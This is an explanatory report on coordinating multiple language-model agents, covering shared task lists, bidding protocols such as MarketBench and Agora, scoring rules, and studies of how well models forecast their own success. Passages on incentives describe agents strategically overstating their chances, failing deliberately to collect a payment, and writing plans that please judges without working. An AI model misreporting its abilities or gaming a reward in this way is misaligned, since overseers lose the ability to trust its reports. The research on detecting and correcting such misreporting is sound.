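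A leader may be more useful when agents have competing goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested groups in which each simulated user had a separate agent and the agents shared resources, such as the money for a group food order. In all four environments, these groups did worse than a single agent serving everyone. When the agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved the results. The game builders had no such conflict because they all had the same goal.

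Agents can also spend too much effort on organisation. The Tom's Hardware article *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a test in which 50 agents had three hours to build a civilisation. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal.

### Identical agents make identical choices

Letting agents choose works best if they choose different things, but copies of one model often don't. In an early version of the game experiment, all 30 agents came online at the same time, and 18 gave their branch (a separate line of changes to the code) the same name, `mvp-game-loop`. When Anthropic asked another group to make something impressive, over half the agents decided to build either a ray tracer (a program that renders images) or a compiler that can compile itself, although they could have discussed their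 plans first.

An atomic claim prevents duplicate work in this situation, but the workers still waste time. If 18 workers try to claim the same subtask, one succeeds and the other 17 have to choose again, and they may then compete for another. Those 18 workers form 153 pairs that want the same subtask, whereas 30 workers picking at random from 300 open subtasks would form only one or two such pairs on average. The program could therefore give each worker a random open subtask or the next one on the list.

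Similar behaviour can also overload a shared resource. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that repeated their requests up to 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. A queue that notifies each agent when its turn comes would remove the reason to keep asking.

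Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more than the agents tested, because they will have different contexts and run on different models. But workers that one orchestrator has just started from the same model are similar to those tested.

### Does choosing their own roles make agents better?

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, reports that agents that chose their own roles beat central coordination by 14%. This seems to contradict the evidence from Cursor, but the agents in the winning method did not choose freely. The study compares four main methods:

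- **Coordinator:** one agent assigns roles to all the others, which then work at the same time.
- **Sequential:** the agents work one after another in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of those before it, then chooses a role or decides not to take part.
- **Broadcast:** all the agents announce the roles they intend to take, then make their final choices at the same time.
- **Shared:** all the agents choose at the same time, and can see only which roles agents took in earlier tasks.

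The 14% is the advantage of Sequential over Coordinator for teams of 16 agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two other models gave similar results, each on 120 tasks:

| Model | Sequential | Coordinator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.875 | 0.767 | +14.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.829 | 0.738 | +12.4% |
| GLM-5 | 0.800 | 0.713 | +12.2% |

These differences are too consistent to be chance, but they don't measure completed tasks. GPT-5.4 gave each answer 1 to 4 points for each of accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use, and the score is the total divided by 16. Claude's average therefore rose from about 3.1 to 3.5 points per criterion. Dochkina notes that AI judges may prefer longer answers. The tasks were synthetic, such as planning a company's move to a stricter security system, so nobody could run the result to see whether it worked.

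A bigger problem is that the winning method differed from the coordinator's in two ways. Its agents chose their own roles, but they also read each other's finished work, while the coordinator's agents worked in parallel. Several phases of the tasks depended on earlier ones, so reading the earlier work would probably have helped even if the coordinator had assigned the roles. A fairer test would have the coordinator assign roles to agents that also work in sequence and read each other's finished work.

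Another of Dochkina's experiments compares free and fixed roles more directly, using teams of eight. Free roles raised Claude's score by 3.5%, from 0.574 to 0.594, but lowered GLM-5's by 9.6%. GLM-5 still gained 12.2% from working in sequence, which suggests that much of the advantage came from seeing finished work rather than from choosing roles.

In a pilot with eight agents using GPT-4.1-mini, the methods that gave agents the most freedom scored lowest. Sequential scored 0.724, Coordinator 0.640, Broadcast 0.510 and Shared 0.503. Dochkina attributes Shared's low score to agents duplicating each other's roles because they couldn't see what the others were choosing. This fits Anthropic's finding that identical agents make similar choices.

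Working in sequence is also slower. If each agent takes one minute, 16 agents need 16 minutes in sequence, but only about two if a coordinator takes a minute to assign the roles and the agents then work in parallel. Dochkina suggests a compromise in which the agents in a small group work in parallel, and each group reads the results of the previous ones.

### Combining a central plan with a shared list

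For most jobs, Anthropic recommends starting with an orchestrator and changing the design only where it causes problems. For example, all work stops if the orchestrator fails. Workers with a shared list can continue with the subtasks already on it, but eventually someone has to add more or decide that the job is finished. Agents that respond to each other's findings with no stopping condition can keep using tokens indefinitely.

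A developer can get many of the benefits of both methods by having the orchestrator write the list and set the rules for claiming subtasks. In the login job, the orchestrator would put the configuration file first and make the four services depend on it. It would list billing ahead of the other services, since billing takes longest and workers might otherwise leave it until last. If one worker has a much better record with billing code, the orchestrator can reserve billing for that worker and leave the other three services open.

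The program that manages the list should also check a worker's permissions before accepting its claim. Otherwise a worker with no access to the database could claim the script that converts live sessions because it was the first one free. Granting access automatically with each claim would be worse, because any worker could then gain access to the live database by being free at the right moment.

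## Assigning subtasks by bids

Bidding is slower than a shared list because the orchestrator waits for several offers before picking one. The wait is worthwhile only if the offers describe the workers accurately, which language-model agents have so far struggled to do.

### The Contract Net Protocol

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how computers in a network could distribute work by bidding. The computer that hands out a task is its manager, and the computer that carries it out is the contractor. In Smith's example, a network maps vehicle traffic over a large area. The managers have plenty of processing power but no sensors, so they need contractors to collect signals.

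The table shows the four main messages in Smith's network and how they might look for the billing program in the login job.

| Message | Contents | Traffic network | Billing program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | A short description of the task, who may bid, what a bid must include and the deadline | Collect signals. Bidders must have a sensor and be in area A. Give your position and list your sensors. | Move billing to the new library. Bidders must be able to edit a copy of `services/billing`. Give your chance of success and expected cost. |
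| Bid | The facts the manager asked for | A position and three sensors, S1, S2 and T1 | 85%, $3 |
| Award | What the winner needs to start | Use sensors S1 and S2. | The full specification |
| Report | Partial or final results | The main features of the signals | The changed code and the test output |

Each computer ranks the announcements it is eligible for, in this case by its distance from the manager, and bids when it is idle. The manager can award the task as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives. Bids are binding, so a computer that wins two tasks has to queue one. A contractor may also divide its task and announce the parts, which makes it the manager of those parts. If a contractor fails, the manager announces the task again.

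If no computer bids, the manager can ask each one to reply immediately whether it is busy, is ineligible or has ranked the task too low. If they are all busy, the manager can wait, but if they are all ineligible, it has to relax its eligibility conditions. A manager that already knows which computer it wants can skip the auction and send the task directly.

The protocol doesn't check whether bids are true, so it relies on bidders to know how suitable they are and report it truthfully, although Smith never states this assumption. The assumption was reasonable for his network, because a computer can look up which sensors it has and has nothing to gain by claiming others. But a worker that gives itself an 85% chance of fixing the billing program is making a forecast, which may be wrong even if the worker has no reason to exaggerate.

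### What accurate bids would be worth

Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, use a simple model to show what an orchestrator could gain from bids. Suppose a finished subtask is worth $10. A strong worker costs $2 per attempt and can do 80% of subtasks, while a cheap worker costs $0.50 and can do 50%. Whether one can do a subtask is independent of whether the other can. With these invented figures, the average gain per subtask is:

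| Method | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the cheap worker | 0.5 × $10 − $0.50 | $4.50 |
| Always use the strong worker | 0.8 × $10 − $2 | $6.00 |
| Run both and keep a successful result | 0.9 × $10 − $2.50 | $6.50 |
| Take bids from workers that know what they can do | 0.5 × $9.50 + 0.5 × 0.8 × $8 | $7.95 |

With bids, the cheap worker does every subtask it can, the strong worker does the remaining ones it can, and no one attempts the 10% that neither can do. Bidding can still help when real workers judge their own abilities imperfectly, but only if their bids give the orchestrator information it doesn't already have.

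### How six models judged their own chances

Fradkin and Krishnan tested whether current models can do this using 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. Six models read the description of each problem and the commands that would test a fix, then estimated their chance of fixing it in one attempt and the number of tokens they would use. The researchers compared these forecasts with the results of actual attempts.

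| Model | Average stated chance | Pass rate | Brier skill | Tokens forecast | Tokens used | Simulated auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | +0.060 | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | +0.018 | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | −0.111 | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | −0.195 | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |
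| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | −0.111 | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | −0.305 | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% |

The models were almost equally good at the tasks, but the chances of success they stated varied widely. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 both passed 80.6% of the tasks, yet one was overconfident by 12 percentage points and the other underconfident by 17.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the chance of passing that a model states for each task and the result, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Brier skill compares this score with what the model would have got by stating its overall pass rate for every task, and is positive if the model did better. Only the two Claude models had positive skill, and only slightly. For the other four, an orchestrator using just the model's overall pass rate would have made better forecasts than the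 model did.

All six models also expected to use fewer tokens than they did. Gemini used 31 times its forecast.

The test may exaggerate these errors. The prompt described a single attempt, but in the runs the models could test and revise their fixes over many turns. An estimate based on one attempt would reasonably put both the chance of success and the token count lower. This can't explain why Gemini was overconfident, though.

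### From a stated chance to a bid

In the simulated auctions, a program turned each model's forecasts into a bid. Suppose a worker receives *b* if it succeeds and pays a penalty *F* if it fails. It also pays the cost of its tokens, *c*, in either case. If its chance of success is *p*, its expected profit is

*pb* − *c* − *F*(1 − *p*).

The lowest bid at which it doesn't expect to lose money is therefore

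*b* = (*c* + *F*(1 − *p*))/*p*.

The program used a penalty of $2, then drew a reserve price, the most the buyer would pay, at random between $0 and $1. If the bid was below the reserve price, the worker won and would receive the reserve price for a successful fix. Each auction had only one bidder, so Gemini never bid against GPT-5.2.

The table shows what this rule does to a worker that has a true success rate of 80.6% and spends $0.10 on tokens.

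| Stated chance | Bid | Auctions won | Expected profit per auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | $0.26 | 74% | $0.01 |
| 80.6% | $0.61 | 39% | $0.06 |
| 63% | $1.33 | 0% | $0 |

The overconfident worker wins often, but at prices that are too low. At a reserve price of $0.40, for example, it earns an average of $0.32 and pays $0.49 in tokens and penalties. The underconfident worker never wins, because no reserve price is above $1.

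The real models' bids varied from task to task, but the pattern was the same. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, even though they passed the same number of tasks. GPT-5.2 earned $0.006 per task, but would have earned $0.385 if it had known exactly which tasks it could do.

Gemini had the highest reported profit, $0.303 per task, but this is hard to reconcile with the $2 penalty. Its income was at most about $0.40 per task, its pass rate times the average reserve price of $0.50. If it won equally often on tasks it passed and tasks it failed, penalties would have cost it about $0.33 per task (0.846 win rate × 0.194 failure rate × $2), leaving at most $0.07. To earn $0.303, it would have needed to bid too high to win most of the tasks it failed, and its negative Brier skill suggests that it didn't. The win rates are therefore better evidence than the reported profits.

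Errors in the token forecasts matter less here because the penalty is much larger than the cost of tokens. If the worker in the example expected to spend $0.02 on tokens instead of $0.10, its bid would fall from $0.61 to $0.51. Token forecasts would matter more for long jobs that cost several dollars to attempt.

Fradkin and Krishnan also tried giving each model a short summary of its own record on the other tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, was told that it had passed 81.5% of them and typically used 2.4 times as many tokens as it forecast. With these summaries, the average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the average pass rate of 79.0%. But average profit hardly changed, falling from $0.085 to $0.082 per task, and Brier skill was still slightly negative. The summaries showed how often each model succeeds, but to bid well a model also needs to know which tasks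 it will fail.

### A market with live agents

In a separate trial, the same six models bid for 50 of the tasks and then carried them out. Each bidder stated a price (its "ask") and a chance of success. A program gave each bid the score

*p* × (value − ask) − (1 − *p*) × penalty − expected cost

and assigned the task to the highest bidder by this measure. If the first attempt failed, a different model could make a second one.

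| Method | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Market, first run | 29 |
| Market, second run | 23 |
| Market, with each bidder shown its own record | 28 |
| Central router | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with two attempts | 24 |

The first run of the market solved five more tasks than GPT-5.2 alone, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.3). It also doesn't show that the bids helped, because the market could use six models while GPT-5.2 had to retry its own failures.

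The central router is a fairer comparison. GPT-5.2-pro read about the tasks and workers, including summaries of the workers' reputations, and assigned the tasks without bids. The workers and limits were the same as in the second run of the market. The router solved 27 tasks and the market 23, so bidding seems to have added nothing. Fradkin and Krishnan mainly blame Gemini, which bid aggressively and took tasks from better workers.

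When bidders saw their own records and had to start from their past pass rate, minus any past overconfidence, the market solved 28 tasks. This result is promising, but the trial is too small to establish which method is best. Two runs of the same market differed by six tasks, which is more than the gap between the market and the router and more than the improvement from showing bidders their records.

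The workers' tools made a bigger difference than the method of assigning tasks. Workers in the market couldn't run tests or revise their fixes within an attempt. Working alone with those tools, GPT-5.2 solved 37 of the 50 tasks.

### Correcting bids with past results

An orchestrator can correct a worker's stated chance before it compares bids. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, do this with a program trained on many public tests. The program groups similar tasks and learns how often each model's stated confidence proves right in each group. It then replaces the stated chance with a corrected one, *p̂*, and calculates the bid

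*p̂*<sup>γ</sup> − β*C*.

Here *C* is a measure of the worker's price and speed, scaled from 0 to 1, and β sets how much *C* matters. The exponent γ is between 0 and 1 and makes small differences between high chances count for less. The worker with the highest bid gets the subtask.

Suppose worker A claims a 95% chance of success and worker B claims 80%. After making such claims on similar tasks, A has succeeded 60% of the time and B 75%. Let A's cost be 0.5, B's cost 0.2, β = 0.1 and γ = 1. A wins by 0.90 to 0.78 without the correction, but B wins by 0.73 to 0.55 with it.

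The table compares the two kinds of auction with the stronger single model on each test.

| Test | Single model | Auction without correction | Auction with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
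| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

Without the correction, the auction did worse than a single model on four of the five tests. The correction helped most on SPIQA, where Grok was better at finding the relevant part of a paper and Qwen was better at reasoning about it. The auction gave Grok 81% of the retrieval subtasks and sent many of the harder reasoning subtasks to Qwen.

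Some of the other gains are less impressive than they look. AIME has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. On MMLU-Pro, dividing the questions into steps raised the score to 70.0% without an auction. Adding the auction raised it to 70.7%, and it reached 71.9% only when the system was given the correct answer after each task. An orchestrator would have that information only if it could check the results reliably.

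The correction is also less useful for unfamiliar work. On SciCode it raised the auction's score by 2.1 points, but only to the level of the single model. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because the program had learned from competitive programming rather than scientific code. They suggest giving unfamiliar subtasks to the strongest worker by default, or to another worker only if its bid is much higher.

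### Combining confidence with a track record

*MetaCogAgent* (Wang and Shu, 2026) uses a simpler correction. Each worker has a record of its success rate on several types of task. The system combines this with the worker's stated confidence:

combined confidence = 0.6 × stated confidence + 0.4 × past success rate.

In one example, a coding agent receives a task that also needs probability theory. It states 45% confidence, and its past success rate on mathematics is 27%, so its combined confidence is 38%. Because this is below the 50% threshold, the system asks the other two agents. A reasoning agent scores 72% and a retrieval agent 21%, so the reasoning agent gets the task. If no agent had reached 50%, all three would have attempted it and voted on the answer.

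When the stated and past rates differ by more than 30 percentage points, the system raises the threshold. A worker that states 90% on a type of task where it has succeeded 30% of the time would need a combined confidence of 62%. After each task, the system moves the recorded success rate a tenth of the way towards 100% for a success or 0% for a failure, so a rate of 27% would rise to about 34% or fall to about 24%.

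On 700 tasks, this method got 82.4% right, compared with 77.1% when all three agents answered every question and voted, and 65.3% for a single agent. Removing the stated confidence lowered the score to 78.1%, and freezing the records lowered it to 79.2%, so both kinds of information seem to help.

These results come from a single run. The three agents were all GPT-4 with different instructions, and GPT-4 also wrote the tasks. Wang and Shu report that the method made only 1,382 model calls, but one assessment and one attempt for each task would take 1,400, so the count seems to leave out some calls.

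The method also requires knowing each task's type and whether the answer was right. A new type of task has no record, and the record for a broad type such as "coding" may be of little use for an unusual coding task. The combined confidence differed from the actual success rate by an average of 13 points on hard tasks and 5 on easy ones.

### Bidding with a plan

Instead of asking workers how confident they are, an orchestrator can ask what they would do. Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, have each worker bid with a short plan:

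1. Every worker writes a plan for the task.
2. A program estimates the cost from the worker's price per token and the length of its plan, since longer plans tend to lead to longer runs.
3. All the workers, including the one that wrote it, score the plan from 0 to 5. The program combines these scores with a measure of how varied the plan's wording is to estimate its value.
4. The plan with the lowest cost minus value wins provisionally.
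5. Cheaper workers look at winning and losing plans from similar past auctions and may submit a better plan.
6. The final winner carries out its plan.

The weight given to each part of the estimate comes from a separate set of training tasks. The auction accounts for less than 1% of the total cost, because writing and scoring a plan takes far fewer tokens than doing the work.

The researchers tested this method with four sizes of the open model Qwen3, using 753 search and coding tasks that take a person up to an hour. On the easiest tasks, the smallest model did about 90% as well as the largest, but on the hardest it did only about 21% as well. A good method should therefore use the large model mainly for hard tasks. The table shows success rates and the average price per million tokens.

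| Tasks | Largest model alone | Auction without step 5 | Full auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, all | 63.8% at $0.36 | 66.4% at $0.24 | 67.3% at $0.21 |
| Search, hardest | 12.5% at $0.36 | 15.6% at $0.26 | 16.3% at $0.23 |
| Coding, all | 58.4% at $0.36 | 59.9% at $0.27 | 61.1% at $0.27 |
| Coding, hardest | 22.8% at $0.36 | 24.1% at $0.31 | 26.1% at $0.29 |

The auction did better than the largest model because the models made different mistakes. The largest model sometimes answered from memory instead of searching, or skipped simple checks, and the other models could often detect these mistakes in its plan. Three systems that chose a model from the task description alone did no better overall than the largest model.

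A plan may be a better basis for choosing an agent than a stated chance of success, such as "85%", because other agents can check the plan for flaws. For example, they can notice that a plan for the billing program never runs the tests. Fradkin and Krishnan don't consider this method a true market, because the workers never set a price based on their own chance of success.

The past plans in step 5 include which plan won the auction, but not whether it worked, so workers learn to write plans that the judges like. The success rate also improved in these tests, but outside workers competing for payment might learn to write persuasive plans that they can't carry out.

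It is also unclear how well the method handles unfamiliar subtasks. If none of the judges understands a task, they may all approve the same bad plan. Alazraki and colleagues tested only search and coding, mostly with small models from one family, and did not test the method with past plans from a different kind of task.

### Payments that reward truthful probabilities

If workers or their owners are paid, the payment can depend on how accurately each worker forecasts its success. A worker should then do best by stating its true chance of success.

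Subtracting the size of the error in a worker's stated chance of success from its payment rewards exaggeration. Suppose a worker states a chance *q*, and the result *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The worker receives $1 minus the absolute difference between *q* and *y*. If its true chance is 80.6%, it would expect about $0.69 by stating 80.6%, but about $0.81 by stating 100%.

The quadratic scoring rule squares the error instead:

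payment = 1 − (*y* − *q*)².

If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected payment is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *q*²].

Multiplying this out gives

1 − *p* + 2*pq* − *q*²,

which is the same as

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

The worker can't change the first two terms by stating a different chance. The last term is a loss that is zero only when *q* = *p*, so an honest report gives the highest expected payment. The Brier score is a good test of forecasts for the same reason, since it averages the squared error that the payment subtracts from 1.

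With a true chance of 80.6%, a worker expects $0.844 if it states 80.6%, $0.828 if it states 93% and $0.813 if it states 63%. These differences may be too small to deter exaggeration when the same forecast also decides who gets the work. Overstating by 12 points costs the worker less than $0.02. If doing so wins it a subtask with a profit of $0.20, the payment would have to be about 13 times larger to remove the incentive to exaggerate.

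The rule can also reward deliberate failure. A worker that states a 0% chance of success and then fails on purpose receives the full $1, which is more than the $0.844 it could expect for honest work. Adding a separate payment of at least $1 for success ensures that deliberate failure never pays better than an honest attempt, ignoring the cost of the work. This payment doesn't encourage exaggeration, because it doesn't depend on the chance the worker stated.

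The auction in MarketBench avoids the first problem in another way. A worker's forecast affects whether it wins but not the price it receives, so exaggerating only wins it subtasks on which it should expect to lose money. With several bidders, this can be a second-price auction, in which the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid for a successful result, with the same penalty for failure. This rewards truthful bids as long as workers also know their costs and pay the penalties.

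### Misjudgement and strategic misreporting

A payment rule gives a worker a reason to report its best estimate of its chance of success, but doesn't improve that estimate. If GPT-5.2's best estimate is 63%, the quadratic rule rewards it for stating 63%, even though it succeeds 80.6% of the time.

The errors in MarketBench look like honest misjudgement, because the models had nothing to gain from their forecasts, which a program later turned into bids. GPT-5.2's low forecasts also made it lose nearly every auction, so they would be a poor strategy. Fradkin and Krishnan mention that in later auctions with several bidders, the framing of the prompt affected bids more than the payment rule affected the accuracy of assignments.

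Agents are more likely to misreport strategically when they belong to different owners. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that without rewards or penalties, such agents have no reason to report their abilities honestly. It proposes a system that assigns tasks according to an agent's declared skills, reputation and current workload, then updates its reputation according to its performance.

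An owner who earns money from every subtask could instruct an agent to state 95% each time. Correcting bids with past results would expose this fairly quickly. But the owner could build a good record on easy subtasks and exaggerate only on difficult ones, which is another reason to keep separate records for different kinds of work. The orchestrator could also offer the same subtask at different prices. If an agent's stated chance rises with the price, the agent is probably responding to the money.

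Payments can change the owner's behaviour because the owner receives the money, but they may not change the model's behaviour unless a developer also uses the scores to train it. If the developer rewards the model with the quadratic score after each attempt, training should move its forecasts towards its actual success rate on tasks that look similar. This could also correct honest misjudgement. Fradkin and Krishnan recommend making self-assessment a goal of training. Such training may not carry over to tasks unlike those in the training set.

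The four workers in the login job belong to the same developer and have no reason to exaggerate, so the orchestrator should use their past results and needn't pay them for accurate forecasts. A penalty makes more sense for an outside agent such as LoginCheck. For the script that converts live sessions, the workers may have no relevant record, and even a truthful forecast could be badly wrong. A trial on a copy of the database is therefore a better guide than any bid.

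## How well agents predict their own success

An orchestrator can use a worker's stated chance of success to judge how likely the worker is to complete a subtask, which depends on calibration, or to decide which of several subtasks to give it, which depends on discrimination. A worker can be good at one and bad at the other, so researchers measure them separately.

### Four measures on ten tasks

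Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks and each completes six. Before starting, agent A gives itself a 60% chance of success on every task. Agent B gives itself a 90% chance on six of the tasks and completes five of them. It gives itself a 70% chance on the other four and completes one.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean overconfidence | 0 points | 22 points | 0 points |
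| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.79 | 1 |

Mean overconfidence is an agent's average stated chance of success minus its actual success rate. Agent B states an average chance of 82% and succeeds 60% of the time, so it is overconfident by 22 percentage points.

This measure misses errors that cancel out. An agent that states 20 points too much on half its tasks and 20 too little on the rest has a mean overconfidence of zero. Expected calibration error avoids the problem by grouping tasks with similar stated chances. It takes the gap between the average stated chance and the success rate in each group, then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For agent B, the gap is 6.7 points at 90% and 45 points at 70%, so the error is

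0.6 × 0.067 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.22.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that an agent gave a higher forecast to a randomly chosen completed task than to a randomly chosen failed one, counting a tie as half. Agent B's results form 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one completed and one failed task. The agent ranks 15 pairs correctly, ties on 8 and gets 1 wrong, so its AUROC is (15 + 4)/24 = 0.79. An agent that guesses at random scores 0.5 on average.

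The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predictions, depends on both calibration and discrimination. The two agents here have the same score because one is better calibrated and the other is better at discrimination.

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts can't help an orchestrator choose between tasks because they are the same for every task. If the orchestrator can give A only five of the ten tasks, it has to pick them at random and can expect three successes. If it gives agent B five of the tasks that B rated at 90%, it can expect about four. The orchestrator could also correct B's forecasts by reading 90% as 83% and 70% as 25%, which would lower B's Brier score on these tasks to 0.16. No such correction would help it choose tasks for A.

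Calibration matters more when the orchestrator compares different workers, or weighs a chance of success against the cost of failure.

### Forecasts on 1,140 coding tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) describes three experiments with Llama, GPT and Claude models. The newest were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both from autumn 2025.

In one experiment, each model read 1,140 short Python problems from the BigCodeBench test and estimated its chance of solving each in a single attempt. The prompt warned that failing after a confident forecast would be a very serious mistake. The models then attempted the problems separately. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a problem before making its forecast.

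Every model was overconfident, despite the warning. Most still did better than chance at telling which problems they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at this, but the Llama and GPT models didn't show this trend. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will predict its own success more accurately.

### Learning from failed contracts

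In another experiment, each model was offered nine coding contracts, one after another. For each contract, it estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The model could see its earlier contracts and decisions, and the results of the contracts it had accepted.

To build the contracts, Barkan and colleagues took 271 problems that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They adjusted the problems slightly for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. Nine contracts allow 2⁹ = 512 sequences of solvable and unsolvable problems, and the researchers used each sequence once. Half the contracts were therefore solvable, so a model that accepted or declined every contract would break even on average. A model with perfect foresight would earn an average of $0.50 per contract.

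Past failures changed some models' decisions much more than others'. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half of what it was offered, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions and still made almost no profit. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

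Even after eight contracts, every model's average stated chance of success was still above 50%. Most models got only a little better at telling the tasks they would succeed at from the ones they would fail, and several smaller models got worse. The models that earned more did so mainly because they accepted fewer contracts.

The prompt included a hint that if the models accepted a contract and then failed, they had been overconfident. A worker without this hint might learn less from its failures. The experiment also leaves out problems that some models can solve and others can't, which is where an orchestrator most needs help choosing a worker.

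Fradkin and Krishnan saw a similar effect in MarketBench when they gave models summaries of past results. The average calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.062.

### Why sensible decisions lost money

If a model believes its chance of success is *p*, the expected profit from a contract is

*p* × $1 − (1 − *p*) × $1 = $(2*p* − 1).

An agent that cares only about average profit should accept a task whenever *p*, its predicted chance of success, is above 50%. If its forecasts are too high, this rule will lead it to accept tasks it should decline.

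Suppose a worker earns $1 for each contract it completes and loses $1 for each one it fails. It is offered ten contracts. It forecasts a 90% chance of success on six, of which it can complete four, and a 75% chance on the other four, of which it can complete one. Since every forecast is above 50%, it accepts all ten and expects to make $6.80, but it completes only five and breaks even. If it had accepted only the contracts it rated at 90%, it would have made $2.

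The worker could reach the better decision by correcting its forecasts, or by being more cautious and requiring a stated chance of success of at least 85% before accepting a job. Caution seems to explain much of the successful models' behavior. Their acceptance rates fell much further than their forecasts, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion.

The researchers conclude that all the models were approximately rational given their forecasts. They grouped each model's decisions by how much it had earned so far and looked for a forecast threshold in each group, such as "accept above 80%". Almost all decisions fit these thresholds. For a model that accepts about half its contracts, this is good evidence that its decisions match its forecasts. But a model that accepts 95% of contracts will fit a very low threshold at least 95% of the time, however it decides.

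They also used the thresholds to work out how much each model valued money. At a threshold *p*, a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so its utility *u* at a profit of *w* dollars satisfies

*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

With a threshold of 80%, for example, losing $1 must be four times as bad as gaining $1 is good. Once you assume that the first dollar has a positive value, the equation guarantees that a model prefers more money to less at any threshold between 0% and 100%. Barkan and colleagues' observation that every model had this preference, as a rational agent would, therefore doesn't show that the models were rational. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that the models mostly acted on their forecasts and that the forecasts were too high.

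### Confidence during a long task

Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents judge their chances of success better once they have seen the code. They had ten OpenAI and Claude models work on 499 problems from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per problem. Each model estimated its chance of success after every call and again after submitting its solution.

The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination, meaning their ability to tell problems they would solve from problems they would fail, improved in the early steps because their confidence rose quickly on the problems they would solve. It then fell below its starting level as their confidence slowly rose on the problems they would fail too. For several of these models, discrimination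 recovered when they reflected on the finished solution.

As they worked, most of the OpenAI models got better at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Across both model families, only four of the ten models were significantly better at this at the end than after the first tool call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. Models that reasoned before answering were no better at predicting their own success than those that didn't.

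In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models in runs of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the step number. An orchestrator might therefore get as good a warning from an unusually long run as from asking the worker how confident it is. The researchers also found that averaging over a whole run could hide overconfidence that appeared only late in the run.

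### Before, during and after harder tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder test whose solutions changed an average of 107 lines across four files. One agent wrote the solution, and a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance that it would work.

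When estimating before the work, the second agent could read the code but not run or change it. When estimating afterwards, it also saw the proposed solution. In another version, its prompt included an instruction to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
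| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All the estimates were far too high. Gemini's estimates before starting work were almost always near 100%, so they were of very little use for telling which problems were harder.

The next table shows how well the estimates separated successes from failures, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper gives them.

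| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

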